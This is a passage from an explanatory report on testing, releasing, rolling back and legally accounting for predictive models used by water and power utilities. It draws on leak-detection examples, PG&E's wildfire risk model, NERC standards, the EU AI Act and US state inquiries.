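The result is inconclusive by the usual standard of 0.05. Even a split of 7 to 1 would have given a p-value of 0.07. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, and the disagreements split in the same proportion, the utility would need about 125 failures, with a split of 15 to 5, to reach 0.04.

An inconclusive test doesn't show that the models are equally good. If every share of wins was equally likely beforehand, the same 6 to 2 split gives a 91% chance that the new model would win most future disagreements. The utility has some evidence for the new model, but not enough to rule out luck.

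The utility can learn more from the failures it has. With only eight disagreements, engineers can examine each one. If both lost failures involved plastic pipes, the new model may be worse at predicting failures in plastic, which will matter more as the utility lays more of it. The analyst can also count smaller events, such as leaks that crews repaired before a burst, if these have similar causes. Records from other years or neighbouring utilities add cases too, though the networks may differ.

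False alarms are far more common than failures, so differences in false alarms between models show up sooner. False alarms also need checking because a model can catch more leaks simply by recommending more digs. A comparison is fair when the models' thresholds are set so that both recommend the same number of digs.

Setting an acceptable loss in advance changes the question from "is it better?" to "could it be much worse?" Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, built release software on this idea for systems that retrieve documents for language models. It gives one of four verdicts:

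- PROMOTE: quality has not dropped by more than the declared margin, cost or delay has fallen, and the candidate passes every hard check.
- REJECT: the evidence favours the existing version.
- INCONCLUSIVE: the evidence doesn't settle the question.
- BLOCK: the evidence isn't fit to judge, perhaps because nobody recorded where the data came from.

For the leak models, the 95% interval for the difference in catch rate runs from roughly 4 percentage points worse to 20 points better. If the utility had declared a margin of 5 points, and the new model clearly led to fewer dry trenches, the verdict would be PROMOTE. With a margin of 2 points, the verdict on the same data would be INCONCLUSIVE. Because the verdict depends on how large a drop in catch rate the utility will accept, the utility has to declare the margin before it sees the results.

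In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a candidate cut costs but gave worse answers, and the software blocked its release. They also report that an early comparison seemed precise but had repeated a single average difference many times instead of using separate observations. A utility can make a similar mistake by counting 30 pipe bursts from one frost as 30 independent failures.

In the project's own test cases, the cautious gating rules blocked 66% of candidates and allowed no loss of quality, whereas choosing by cost or speed alone allowed a loss in 25% of cases. The researchers warn that these aren't real-world rates, and that a gate that blocks too often can encourage teams to bypass it.

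The record of every verdict on a model includes the data versions, results, reasons and any contrary evidence. For a utility, the entries on refused candidates may be the most useful, because if developers try ten versions and submit only the best one, its lead over the old model could easily be luck.

### What the wrong model would cost

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the harm each error causes, which a significance test leaves out. ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", the UK principle that a company must reduce a risk until further reduction would be out of proportion to the benefit. The researchers, some of them from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, define model risk as the expected harm from a model's wrong or unhelpful outputs. For each combination of true condition and model output, they multiply the probability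 of the condition by the probability of the output in that condition and by the harm from what people then do, and add up the results.

Their example is software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compare three arrangements: an inspector examines every image, the software decides alone, or the inspector checks only the images that the software flags for one of the two more serious defects. These are cracking and lack of penetration, in which the weld metal doesn't fill the joint. The table gives the expected cost per image, including repairs and later failures.

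| True condition | Inspector | Software alone | Software, then inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound weld | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The software recognised all 60 welds with lack of penetration in the test, yet it costs more than the inspector on these welds. Because 60 successes don't prove that it never misses one, the researchers start their count as if the software had already given each of the four possible answers once, which puts the chance of a miss at 1 in 64. In their model, a missed defect of this kind costs £97,500 on average, so that chance adds about £1,500 per weld.

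The result is sensitive to that starting assumption. If each possible answer counted as a quarter of a case instead of a whole one, the software's cost would fall to about £3,390, almost the same as the inspector's. The researchers also assume that the inspector never makes a mistake, which they call unrealistic but the hardest test for the software.

Sending flagged images to the inspector saves money on sound welds because it prevents needless repairs. It costs more on cracked welds because the utility pays for the inspection, but the inspector never sees the cracks the software missed. Assuming the three defects are equally common, this arrangement is better than inspecting everything only if more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. A gas company could therefore be right to approve it in spring and wrong to keep using it in autumn because a new contractor welds badly, even though the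 software hasn't changed.

The method also estimates the value of further testing. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, knowing the software's true reliability would be worth at most £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the choice of arrangement. Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that a company should test where the result could change its decision, which isn't always where the company is most uncertain.

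The same reasoning can help with the two leak models. Suppose the utility has 50 failures a year, each missed failure costs 36,000 more than a caught one, and both models give the same number of false alarms. Under the starting assumption that gave the 91% chance, the new model should catch about 3.2 more failures a year, worth about 115,000. Knowing for certain which model is better would be worth less than 4,000 a year, because the old one is probably not better and, if it is, probably not by much. Waiting another year or two for a significant result would then cost far more than the certainty is worth.

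But the calculation treats all failures alike. If the failures that only the old model catches cost more than about 2.3 times as much as those that only the new model catches, the utility should keep the old one. The calculation also leaves out faults that no test has revealed yet. Promotion therefore remains a judgement, and the operational owner has to weigh these possibilities, and who would suffer from them, against the benefit of acting now. Limited use is often a sensible compromise because it starts to deliver the benefit while keeping any mistake small.

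### When a new version reorders the work

Unlike the leak models, which recommend digs for the coming days, a planning model can direct work that takes years, so a new version may arrive when half the work is under way. PG&E's Wildfire Distribution Risk Model ranks segments of local power line for jobs such as burying lines, fitting covered wires and trimming trees. It estimates risk over a whole fire season and is not used for daily shutoff decisions.

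Some rankings changed sharply between the 2019 and 2021 versions of PG&E's model, according to internal company emails in a federal court file. Brunswick 1103 fell from 8th to 2,144th, while a segment of another line, Middletown 1102, rose from about 980th to 13th. Staff found the versions hard to compare because PG&E had redrawn many segment boundaries, and the segment ranked 8th in the 2021 version hadn't been in the 2019 model.

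In April 2021, PG&E staff compared segment ranks in different versions of the part of the model that estimates a fire's consequences (PG&E, 2021). They discussed a chart of the segments whose ranks changed most and planned to ask the company's public safety specialists whether the model captured the high-risk segments. These are extreme cases that staff picked out, so they don't show how far a typical segment moved. A similar list is worth preparing for every release, because large moves are the most likely to reveal a data error or a useful discovery.

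Version 4, which PG&E developed in 2023, changed the order again. According to PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024), 80% of the risk in areas of high fire threat is now spread over 14,600 miles of line, up from 10,000 miles in version 3. The average mile in that group therefore carries about a third less of the total risk, which weakens the case for concentrating expensive work on a few places. PG&E attributes the change mainly to its model of how destructive a fire would be, which now simulates 24 hours of a fire instead of eight and factors in how easily residents could escape and firefighters could respond.

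Part of the reordering reflects a choice of unit rather than a better prediction. PG&E began ranking segments by risk per mile at the request of the teams that plan line work. The unit can matter a great deal. PG&E's *Revised 2025 WMP Update and Revised 2023-2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2024) gives a Clayton segment the highest total risk, at 125, with a Balch segment just behind at 124, but per mile Balch scores 0.84 and Clayton only 0.22. Energy Safety later told PG&E to revise its tables of top-risk segments because they didn't match the per-mile ranking the company used to set priorities.

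Some parts of a new version can also be better than others. The plan rates each component by how well it separates places with ignitions from places without, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The component for electrical failures on poles scores 0.85. Of the four components PG&E added in version 4, the one for fuses scores 0.68, switches 0.61, capacitor banks 0.55 and a type of protective device 0.47. The last two cover only about 4% of ignitions, so they can't distort the overall ranking much. PG&E advises planners to follow the stronger components more closely, but its combined risk score for strengthening lines includes all four new components.

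The work a model directs comes long after the model itself. PG&E expected version 4 to guide inspections and repairs from 2025, and slow work such as burying lines from 2026. It will not redesign projects already scoped and started under earlier versions. PG&E also claims in its documentation that work plans do not become outdated or incorrect when a new version appears, because the versions are statistical estimates and can have similar predictive power.

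Crews need stable plans, and the next version of the model might move a project back up the list, so there is a fair argument against redesigning a project whenever its rank slips from 40th to 90th. The argument is much weaker for a line that drops from 8th to 2,144th. Work that PG&E justified by the old rank may no longer be the best use of the money, and someone should at least check whether it is.

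The check should compare the remaining cost with the remaining benefit. Suppose burying a line costs 10 million, and the new model lowers the estimated benefit from 12 million to 6 million. If the utility has spent 2 million, finishing would cost another 8 million for a benefit of 6 million, so it should stop unless there are other reasons to continue. If it has spent 7 million, finishing would cost 3 million and is worthwhile. A project that hasn't started should compete for money with the other projects on the new list.

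When a commitment to a regulator depends on a model's risk ranking, it should specify the model version. PG&E (2022) had committed to do 80% of its 2021 enhanced tree work on the top 20% of risk-ranked miles, and whether the same felled trees count towards that target depends on which version of the ranking applies. The company keeps the results of older versions for audits, so an outsider can check the work against the list that crews had at the time.

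### A penalty for breaking with habit

Operators often override a model that departs from what they usually do, so Gu and colleagues built their habits into the factory system's release test. It scores each candidate control policy as

0.3 × reward + 0.2 × stability − 0.5 × departure

The reward has three terms. The first is higher when the process stays close to its targets. The second, stability, measures how far inside their limits the results stay. The third, departure, is a penalty based on how far the recommended settings are from those that operators normally choose, and it has as much weight as the other two terms combined.

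There is a reasonable case for the penalty. A recommendation that operators always override improves nothing, and experienced people may avoid an unusual setting for good reasons that are missing from the data. When the company switched off the penalty at one factory for six months, operators overrode 23% of the policies, although all had passed the technical tests.

The 23% figure is weak evidence. It comes from 15 policies, and no whole number of policies out of 15 makes 23%, so the researchers must have counted in a way they don't explain. They also don't report how many policies operators overrode with the penalty switched on, and an override doesn't show that the policy was bad.

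The penalty can block real improvements because it treats good and bad departures alike. In an invented example with every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, a familiar policy has a reward of 0.6, stability of 0.6 and a departure of 0.1, for a total of 0.25. A better but unfamiliar policy has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, for a total of 0.15, so the system would choose the familiar one. In British electricity dispatch, such a penalty would have lowered the score of software for using cheaper batteries instead of the large gas plants that engineers were used to instructing.

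A utility can protect trust without penalising novelty. When a model's advice departs sharply from usual practice, the utility can extend the shadow run and meet with the operators who would have to act on the advice. As with switching layouts, it can turn physical objections into constraints and try out advice that is merely unfamiliar in one district or on a simulator. Firm limits on the size of each change, like those in RAND's simulation, also guard against large errors without favouring familiar actions.

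### Taking a model out of service

Before the model goes live, the release file should list the triggers for a rollback, with limits set out in the detail an operator needs.

| Trigger | Who acts | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of sensors send no readings for an hour | Shift operator | Manual procedure, because the old model needs the same readings |
| Twice as many dig recommendations in a day as on any day of the shadow run | Shift operator | Previous model with its own threshold |
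| At most 4 leaks in a batch of 20 digs, when the utility expected 10 | Operational owner | Previous model with its own threshold |
| One recommendation that would have endangered a crew | Shift operator, immediately | Manual procedure until engineers find the cause |

The limit for each trigger is a trade-off between missed problems and false alarms. If half of all recommended digs find leaks, a batch of 20 will find 4 or fewer leaks only 0.6% of the time, so the third trigger will rarely withdraw a sound model. If the true share has fallen to 20%, the trigger will be met in 63% of batches. A utility that wants to react faster could raise the limit to 6 and accept more needless rollbacks.

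A fallback works only if it doesn't have the same fault as the model it replaces. The factories that Gu and colleagues describe always keep a conventional controller running beside the learned one, and it takes over at once when the learned one fails or an operator overrides it. A utility can similarly run the old leak model alongside the new one on each night's data, so that the old model's results are ready in the morning. It should also switch to the fallback in a drill, because an old model that nobody has run for a year may not work with the new pipe codes, and a manual procedure may require more people than the night shift has.

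Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes a rule for who may stop an automated system in power grids, buildings and traffic control. Duty engineers can pause it for up to four hours when they see an immediate risk, and someone has to log and review each pause. City officials and a civic board can order longer stops on other grounds, such as unequal treatment of residents. Mushkani tested the approach only in simulations, but the engineers' pause would suit a utility well, because an operator who suspects a fault at 3 a.m. could stop the software's recommendations without first having to persuade a manager.

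When the four-hour limit expires, a senior person should have to decide what happens next, and the suspect model shouldn't restart automatically if nobody answers. The operational owner should approve its return only after engineers have found the fault and replayed the affected cases. Operators also need to know that nobody will blame them for a cautious stop that proves unnecessary, or they will wait too long to stop the model.

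Stopping the software can do harm if an action is half complete. If an operator withdraws a switching plan after three of its five steps, the grid may be in a state that neither the old plan nor the new one covers. For each kind of action, the rollback instructions should specify whether to finish it, reverse it or hold it while an engineer checks.

Restoring the old software changes future recommendations but not past ones. Suppose a faulty leak model was in service for 12 days. Engineers run the stored inputs through the restored version and find 60 pipe sections where the recommendation changes. At 30 of them, the restored model recommends a dig and the faulty one didn't. These come first because leaks may still be running there. At another 10, crews haven't started the digs the faulty model had recommended, so the duty manager can put them on hold.

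Crews have already finished the other 20 digs. The utility can repair the road, tell residents what happened and compensate a shop that lost customers, but it can't undo the disruption. A power cut is harder to put right, especially for someone who depends on medical equipment. The field results from the 20 digs are still valid, and the developers should keep them in the training data with a note of the model version that led to them.

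## Legal duties and the record of a decision

A shop that loses customers because of a needless trench will usually seek compensation from the utility, whether a manager or a model chose where to dig. Paying the shop doesn't establish who made the mistake or who is responsible for preventing another.

### Who answers for harm

Authority to act is the power to accept or refuse a recommendation. Responsibility for the tool covers choosing it, testing it, supplying its data and withdrawing it. Legal liability is the duty to pay compensation or a penalty.

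Authority over a decision, responsibility for the software and liability to customers can fall on different parties. In the Vermont trial, software displayed a switching plan for the wrong place. On a live network, an operator who followed that plan would have had the authority to refuse it. Whoever installed the software without adequate tests would have been responsible for the tool, and customers who lost power would have taken their claims to the utility.

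The table gives the usual position, which varies between countries and contracts.

| | Authority to act | Responsibility for the tool | Usual liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Accepts or refuses a recommendation | Reports suspected faults | Mostly workplace discipline; personal liability in serious cases |
| Operational owner | Sets thresholds, approves and withdraws models | Testing and monitoring | As for the operator, sometimes with extra duties under safety law |
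| Utility | Grants authority to its staff | Purchase, data, training and staffing | Compensation and regulatory penalties |
| Vendor | Usually none | Design, instructions, warnings about known faults | To the utility under contract, sometimes to injured people under product law |
| Regulator | Makes rules, may approve methods | The quality of its own approvals | Seldom pays compensation, but answers to courts and legislators |

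In many legal systems, an employer must pay for harm that its staff cause through negligence at work. A bad outcome doesn't prove negligence, because a court typically asks what a reasonably careful person would have done with the same information. Whether a duty manager followed or refused the software's recommendation therefore doesn't by itself decide whether she was at fault. Refusing leaves her more exposed, though, because a claimant can produce the written recommendation she rejected.

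Some rules make a utility liable even if it took reasonable precautions. California courts, for example, can make an electricity utility pay for property that its equipment burned. A good record of its decisions wouldn't remove this liability, but could help the utility persuade the regulator that it acted prudently and should recover some of the cost from customers.

Vendors often limit their liability by contract. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from December 2026, treat software as a product and let injured people claim from its maker without proving negligence. A court can presume a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so a utility's own claims against a vendor still depend on its contract. Before buying a tool, a utility should secure access to the logs and to old versions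 of the model, because it may need both to investigate a failure.

### Authority in North American control rooms

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the binding reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. These standards don't apply to water supply or to most local power lines.

The reliability standard TOP-001 contains a duty to act. AESO's *TOP 001 AB 6*, the version for Alberta, Canada, takes effect on 1 January 2028. It requires each "operator of a transmission facility", meaning the company and not the person at the desk, to maintain reliability through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions. The US version gives companies a similar duty, which they fulfil through control-room staff who must hold a NERC certificate. The duty is the same whether or not software recommended the action, so a company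 can't transfer it to a vendor.

The Alberta standard accepts dated operator logs and time-stamped voice recordings as evidence that a company acted. A log entry such as "opened breaker at 2:02 p.m." could therefore serve as evidence without showing what the software had recommended or why the operator agreed. Recent US versions let companies discard these records after 90 days unless an investigation requires them. An investigator who wants to compare a year of recommendations with the decisions made needs a separate record.

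NERC's change-control standard, CIP-010, requires companies to authorise and document changes to software on important control systems, and to check that the changes haven't weakened security. It doesn't require them to test whether a new model predicts overloads better than the old one, so a company has to arrange its own accuracy tests before it releases a model. The standard mainly covers systems whose failure could affect the grid within 15 minutes, so a tool that only plans tomorrow's switching may fall outside it. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a vendor's blog post, points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for models that learn by themselves or change often.

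In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC said the operator should have the final input. White papers aren't binding, so NERC can't fine a company for ignoring this one. The principle is useful only if operators have the time and information to apply it.

Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), an article by a law firm, describes a newer NERC guideline, from May 2026, on very large electricity users. This guideline is also voluntary. It describes how some large users cut their demand abruptly or make it oscillate within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond. Engineers therefore have to settle the response beforehand, as they do with protection relays. The guideline doesn't deal with AI advice to operators.

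### Does the EU AI Act cover a tool that only advises?

The EU AI Act places demanding duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for this category were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

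A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that in critical infrastructure such a component directly protects the infrastructure, people or property but isn't necessary for the system to function. They give water pressure monitoring as an example. Components used only for cybersecurity aren't safety components.

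The table applies these tests to four tools. The classifications are interpretations of the Act, not rulings.

| Tool | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks pipes for replacement over five years | Probably not | It supports ordinary maintenance, and an error affects safety only indirectly |
| Forecasts demand so that the utility can buy power | Probably not | It serves cost and ordinary operation |
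| Monitors pressure and warns of a burst main | Probably | It closely resembles the example in the recitals |
| Recommends power shutoffs before a windstorm | Probably | It directly protects people from fire |

A person makes the final decision in all four cases, so requiring human approval isn't enough to take a tool outside the Act. The Mill Lane leak model is harder to classify. If the utility uses it only to save water, it is probably not a safety component. If the utility relies on it to find leaks before they undermine a road, a failure could endanger people. The vendor's instructions and sales material matter because they show the provider's intended purpose, which is relevant to classification under the Act.

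A tool on the high-risk list can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing decisions. To qualify, it must perform a limited role, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. Software that merges duplicate leak reports could qualify, but a ranking that largely determines where crews dig would be unlikely to, even if a manager signs every order. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment of the tool.

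The Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. A utility should check a borderline tool against those examples, though only the courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act. If the tool's classification is still unclear, it makes sense to keep the logs and arrange the oversight anyway, because the utility needs them to investigate its own mistakes.

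### What a covered utility would have to do

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people monitor the system's operation and identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system. The article doesn't list the fields a leak model should record or expressly require the manager's reason for refusing a recommendation, so a utility could comply and still be unable to explain a decision.

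Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiment with clinicians and withheld predictions suggests that awareness alone is weak protection against this bias.

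Articles 12 and 14 mainly bind the provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. Article 26 binds the deployer, here the utility. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative
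- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it may be dangerous
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period
- tell affected workers and their representatives before it introduces the system in the workplace.

A utility that builds a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer and has both sets of duties.

Article 26 requires a utility to support the people it assigns to oversee the system, and a utility that gives a control room overseer 600 alerts in a shift would find it hard to argue that it had done so. The six-month minimum for logs is too short for many leaks, because a leak the software misses in March may not reach the surface until November. In England, people usually have six years to sue for property damage, which is a better starting point for deciding how long to keep the record.

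The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure from that right. A household that loses power before a windstorm would therefore have to rely on other laws or the utility's own policy to learn why.

### State inquiries and voluntary guidance

US states have begun by asking utilities how they use AI. On 24 March 2026, the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) announced a docket, or formal public file, about using AI to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably. Priest reports in *Power play* that the commissioner wrote to the state's largest electric, gas and water utilities the same day to ask how they use AI or plan to. New York's inquiry put more weight on the risks than Arizona's, which began with the possible benefits.

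New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to require utilities to report on their use of AI every six months. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, describes the order as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. Officials want to know what kinds of AI the utilities use and for what, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. They consider the failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure a new category of risk. Utilities have 60 days to file their first reports, so the deadline is in mid-November. National Grid has said it will provide the inventory.

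The order requires utilities to report, and the commission will use their answers to decide what further rules it needs. An inventory can show that a utility uses a model to send crews to leaks, but not whether managers catch the model's errors. The commission could learn much more by asking for the share of recommendations that staff reject and the results of any tests with planted errors.

Connecticut may go further. In October 2026, the state's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned its utility regulator to investigate utilities' use of AI. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the protocols for its use and any outside vendors. The request covers electric, gas and water systems and cites statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI (Keller,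 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). The petition places no duty on the utilities. Asking about human oversight is more useful than asking only for an inventory, but a utility could answer "an operator approves every action" unless the regulator asks for evidence.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. A tool that only ranks pipes may not count as controlling infrastructure under the law, so much of the software in this field could fall outside it.

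In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries published voluntary principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, by Wills, lists four principles: understanding AI, considering its use, governance, and oversight with safe fallbacks. The second could save a utility the most trouble, because a utility that decides not to connect a tool to its valves needs no emergency procedure for when the tool closes the wrong one.

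Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It recommends good practice in governance, risk and staff competence but creates no new legal duties. Companies' licences and existing safety law remain binding, so a network company can't excuse a dangerous decision by showing that it followed the guidance.

### One leak, field by field

None of these documents provides a complete template for recording one decision, but *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) is a useful starting point. It describes a text classifier that returns yes, no or "to be decided". For each case, the software stores an identifier for the input, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final answer. The thresholds are kept outside the model and have their own version history, so a reviewer can rerun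 a case and check whether a different threshold would have changed the answer.

The paper claims that logging makes decisions reviewable, but not that it makes them correct. In the developer's own test on 44,597 cases, the classifier was right 82.6% of the time, so a complete log would have included about 7,760 wrong answers. Nobody tested the classifier on a utility. The stored fields also don't include what a person decided, why, or what happened next.

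A utility should add those fields and store the inputs themselves, not only an identifier for them. If a clerk later corrects a pipe's age in the database, a reviewer who follows the identifier will find the new age, and the model may then give a different score.

The following record continues the Mill Lane example, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Question an investigator can answer |
|---|---|---|
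| Case and time | Mill Lane, opened Tuesday 6 October 2026, 5:10 a.m. | When could the utility first have known? |
| Inputs as received | Night flow 8 litres per second, usually 6; hiss at nearby valves; pipe age, material and repairs | What evidence did the model have? |
| Gaps in the data | East-end logger silent since Sunday | Was anything important missing? |
| Model version | Leak model 4.2, with a link to its approval file | Which tool produced the score, and who approved it? |
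| Score and rank | 0.62, third of 1,000 sections | How strong was the case for digging here first? |
| Threshold | 0.5; the network manager chose it on 3 March to match the number of crews | Who decided that this score was high enough? |
| Recommendation | Dig today | What did the software advise, or did it abstain? |
| Screen | Saved view, including the flag for the silent logger | What could the manager see? |
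| Person and authority | Duty manager 17, who may order or refuse digs | Did this person have the right to decide? |
| Time and workload | Opened at 8:50 a.m., decided at 9:40; six other open cases | Was there time for a real review? |
| Decision | No dig yet; technician to listen tonight | Did the manager follow, change or refuse the advice? |
| Reason | Workshop began a night shift on Monday; its owner confirmed this by telephone | What did the manager know that the model didn't? |
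| Deadline and default | Dig at noon on Wednesday if there is no new reading | What would have happened if nobody had acted? |
| Action | At 2:15 a.m. the technician closed the workshop's supply. Flow fell only to 7.5 and the hiss continued. Manager ordered a dig at 7:30. | Did staff carry out the decision? |
| Field result | Crew found a cracked joint and repaired it by 4 p.m. on Wednesday | Was there a leak, and how long did it run? |
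| Later changes | On 9 October an analyst added the workshop's night use to the model's data | Did the utility learn from the case? |

The software can fill in everything down to the screen view, as well as the manager's identity and the times. The manager has to enter only the decision, the reason and the default. If this takes two minutes and the utility handles 50 dig recommendations a week, the records take 100 minutes a week. That is reasonable for excavations but not for electricity dispatch.

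Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. If the manager misread the workshop's address, she should add a dated correction and leave the original visible. The system should also save the reason for a decision before the crew reports back, because people can easily write a better reason once they know the result.

Engineers can use the saved inputs to check the tool as well as the manager's decision. They can run version 4.2 on the same readings and see whether it gives 0.62 again. If it gives 0.35, the utility may have been using a different version from the one it approved, or someone may have changed the inputs. Engineers should find out why the results differ before anyone questions the manager's judgement.

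### From the record to the people responsible

Suppose the road on Mill Lane had collapsed on Tuesday night and injured a cyclist. The utility would probably face the claim, but the record could lead investigators to different people inside and outside it:

- If the duty manager never telephoned the workshop and invented the confirmation, she would have to answer for that.
- If she had 50 open cases and 30 seconds for each, the more important questions would be for whoever staffed the shift.
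- If the network manager had raised the threshold to 0.65 the week before, the software would have recommended nothing, and he would have to explain the change.
- If the saved view lacked the flag for the silent logger, investigators should ask who designed and approved the screen.
- If the vendor knew that version 4.2 underestimated leaks in old iron pipes and told nobody, the utility might have a claim against the vendor.

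Several of these could be true at once. Investigators should therefore look beyond the last person who handled the decision, who is often the easiest to find. The regulator may also share the fault if it approved the threshold without checking its effect on safety, even if the cyclist has no legal claim against it.

### Hindsight, surveillance and defensive records

A detailed record can make a decision look worse in hindsight. In the original example, the software was right about Mill Lane, and the manager's delay let the leak run for about another day. A hostile reader could use the record to argue that the manager ignored a correct warning.

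The record also contains what is needed to answer this charge. Take the earlier costs of 4,000 for a dry trench and 200 for a technician's visit. The leak lost 1.5 litres per second, or about 130 cubic metres in a day, which at a price of 1 per cubic metre costs 130. If p is the probability of a leak, digging at once wastes 4,000 × (1 − p) on average, while listening first costs 200 + 130 × p. Listening is cheaper unless

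p > 3,800 / 4,130 ≈ 0.92

The manager's choice was sound even if she fully believed the software's 0.62. The calculation assumes that the technician's test is reliable and that a day's delay wastes only water. If the leak had a 1% chance of causing a collapse that would do 500,000 of harm, the delay would cost a further 5,000 × p, and digging at once would be better if p were above about 0.42. Investigators should therefore ask what the manager knew about the danger of a collapse. They might also conclude that the software should have recommended sending a technician first, a change that would improve every similar case.

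The utility can further reduce hindsight bias by hiding the field result from reviewers until they have judged the decision. It should also mix cases that ended badly with similar ones that ended well. If reviewers approve the same reasoning in both kinds of case, the bad outcome probably had more to do with chance or the procedure than with the manager.

Staff may also reasonably see the record as surveillance, because a supervisor could use the times, workloads and refusals in it to rank managers by speed or obedience. Such rankings would discourage managers from making a second telephone call. The utility can store a code instead of a name and let only an investigator link the code to the manager. It can also agree with staff in advance not to use the record in routine appraisals, and leave out information it doesn't need, such as every mouse movement. Complete anonymity would defeat the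 record's purpose, because someone has to be able to ask the manager what she meant.

These limits won't remove the fear entirely, because a court can order a utility to disclose its records. The utility therefore shouldn't promise staff that nobody outside will see them. The record can also protect staff. Without the entry for time and workload, the utility could claim that a manager who had only 30 seconds to review a case had reviewed it carefully.

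Defensive record-keeping is the hardest of these problems to fix. If people expect blame, they write "reviewed all available information" and follow the software because that is easier to defend. Lawyers may advise a utility to record less so there is less to disclose. Both responses change the length of the record for reasons unrelated to the leak.

Asking for checkable facts works better than asking for a justification. "Workshop owner confirmed a night shift at 9:30" is short, and an investigator can verify it. For actions that could cause serious harm, the manager should also give a reason when she accepts the recommendation, so that accepting isn't easier than refusing. Managers will still sometimes write what protects them. If refusals fall sharply after the utility introduces the record, but the software has not become more accurate, the utility should suspect that managers have stopped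 objecting and ask them why.
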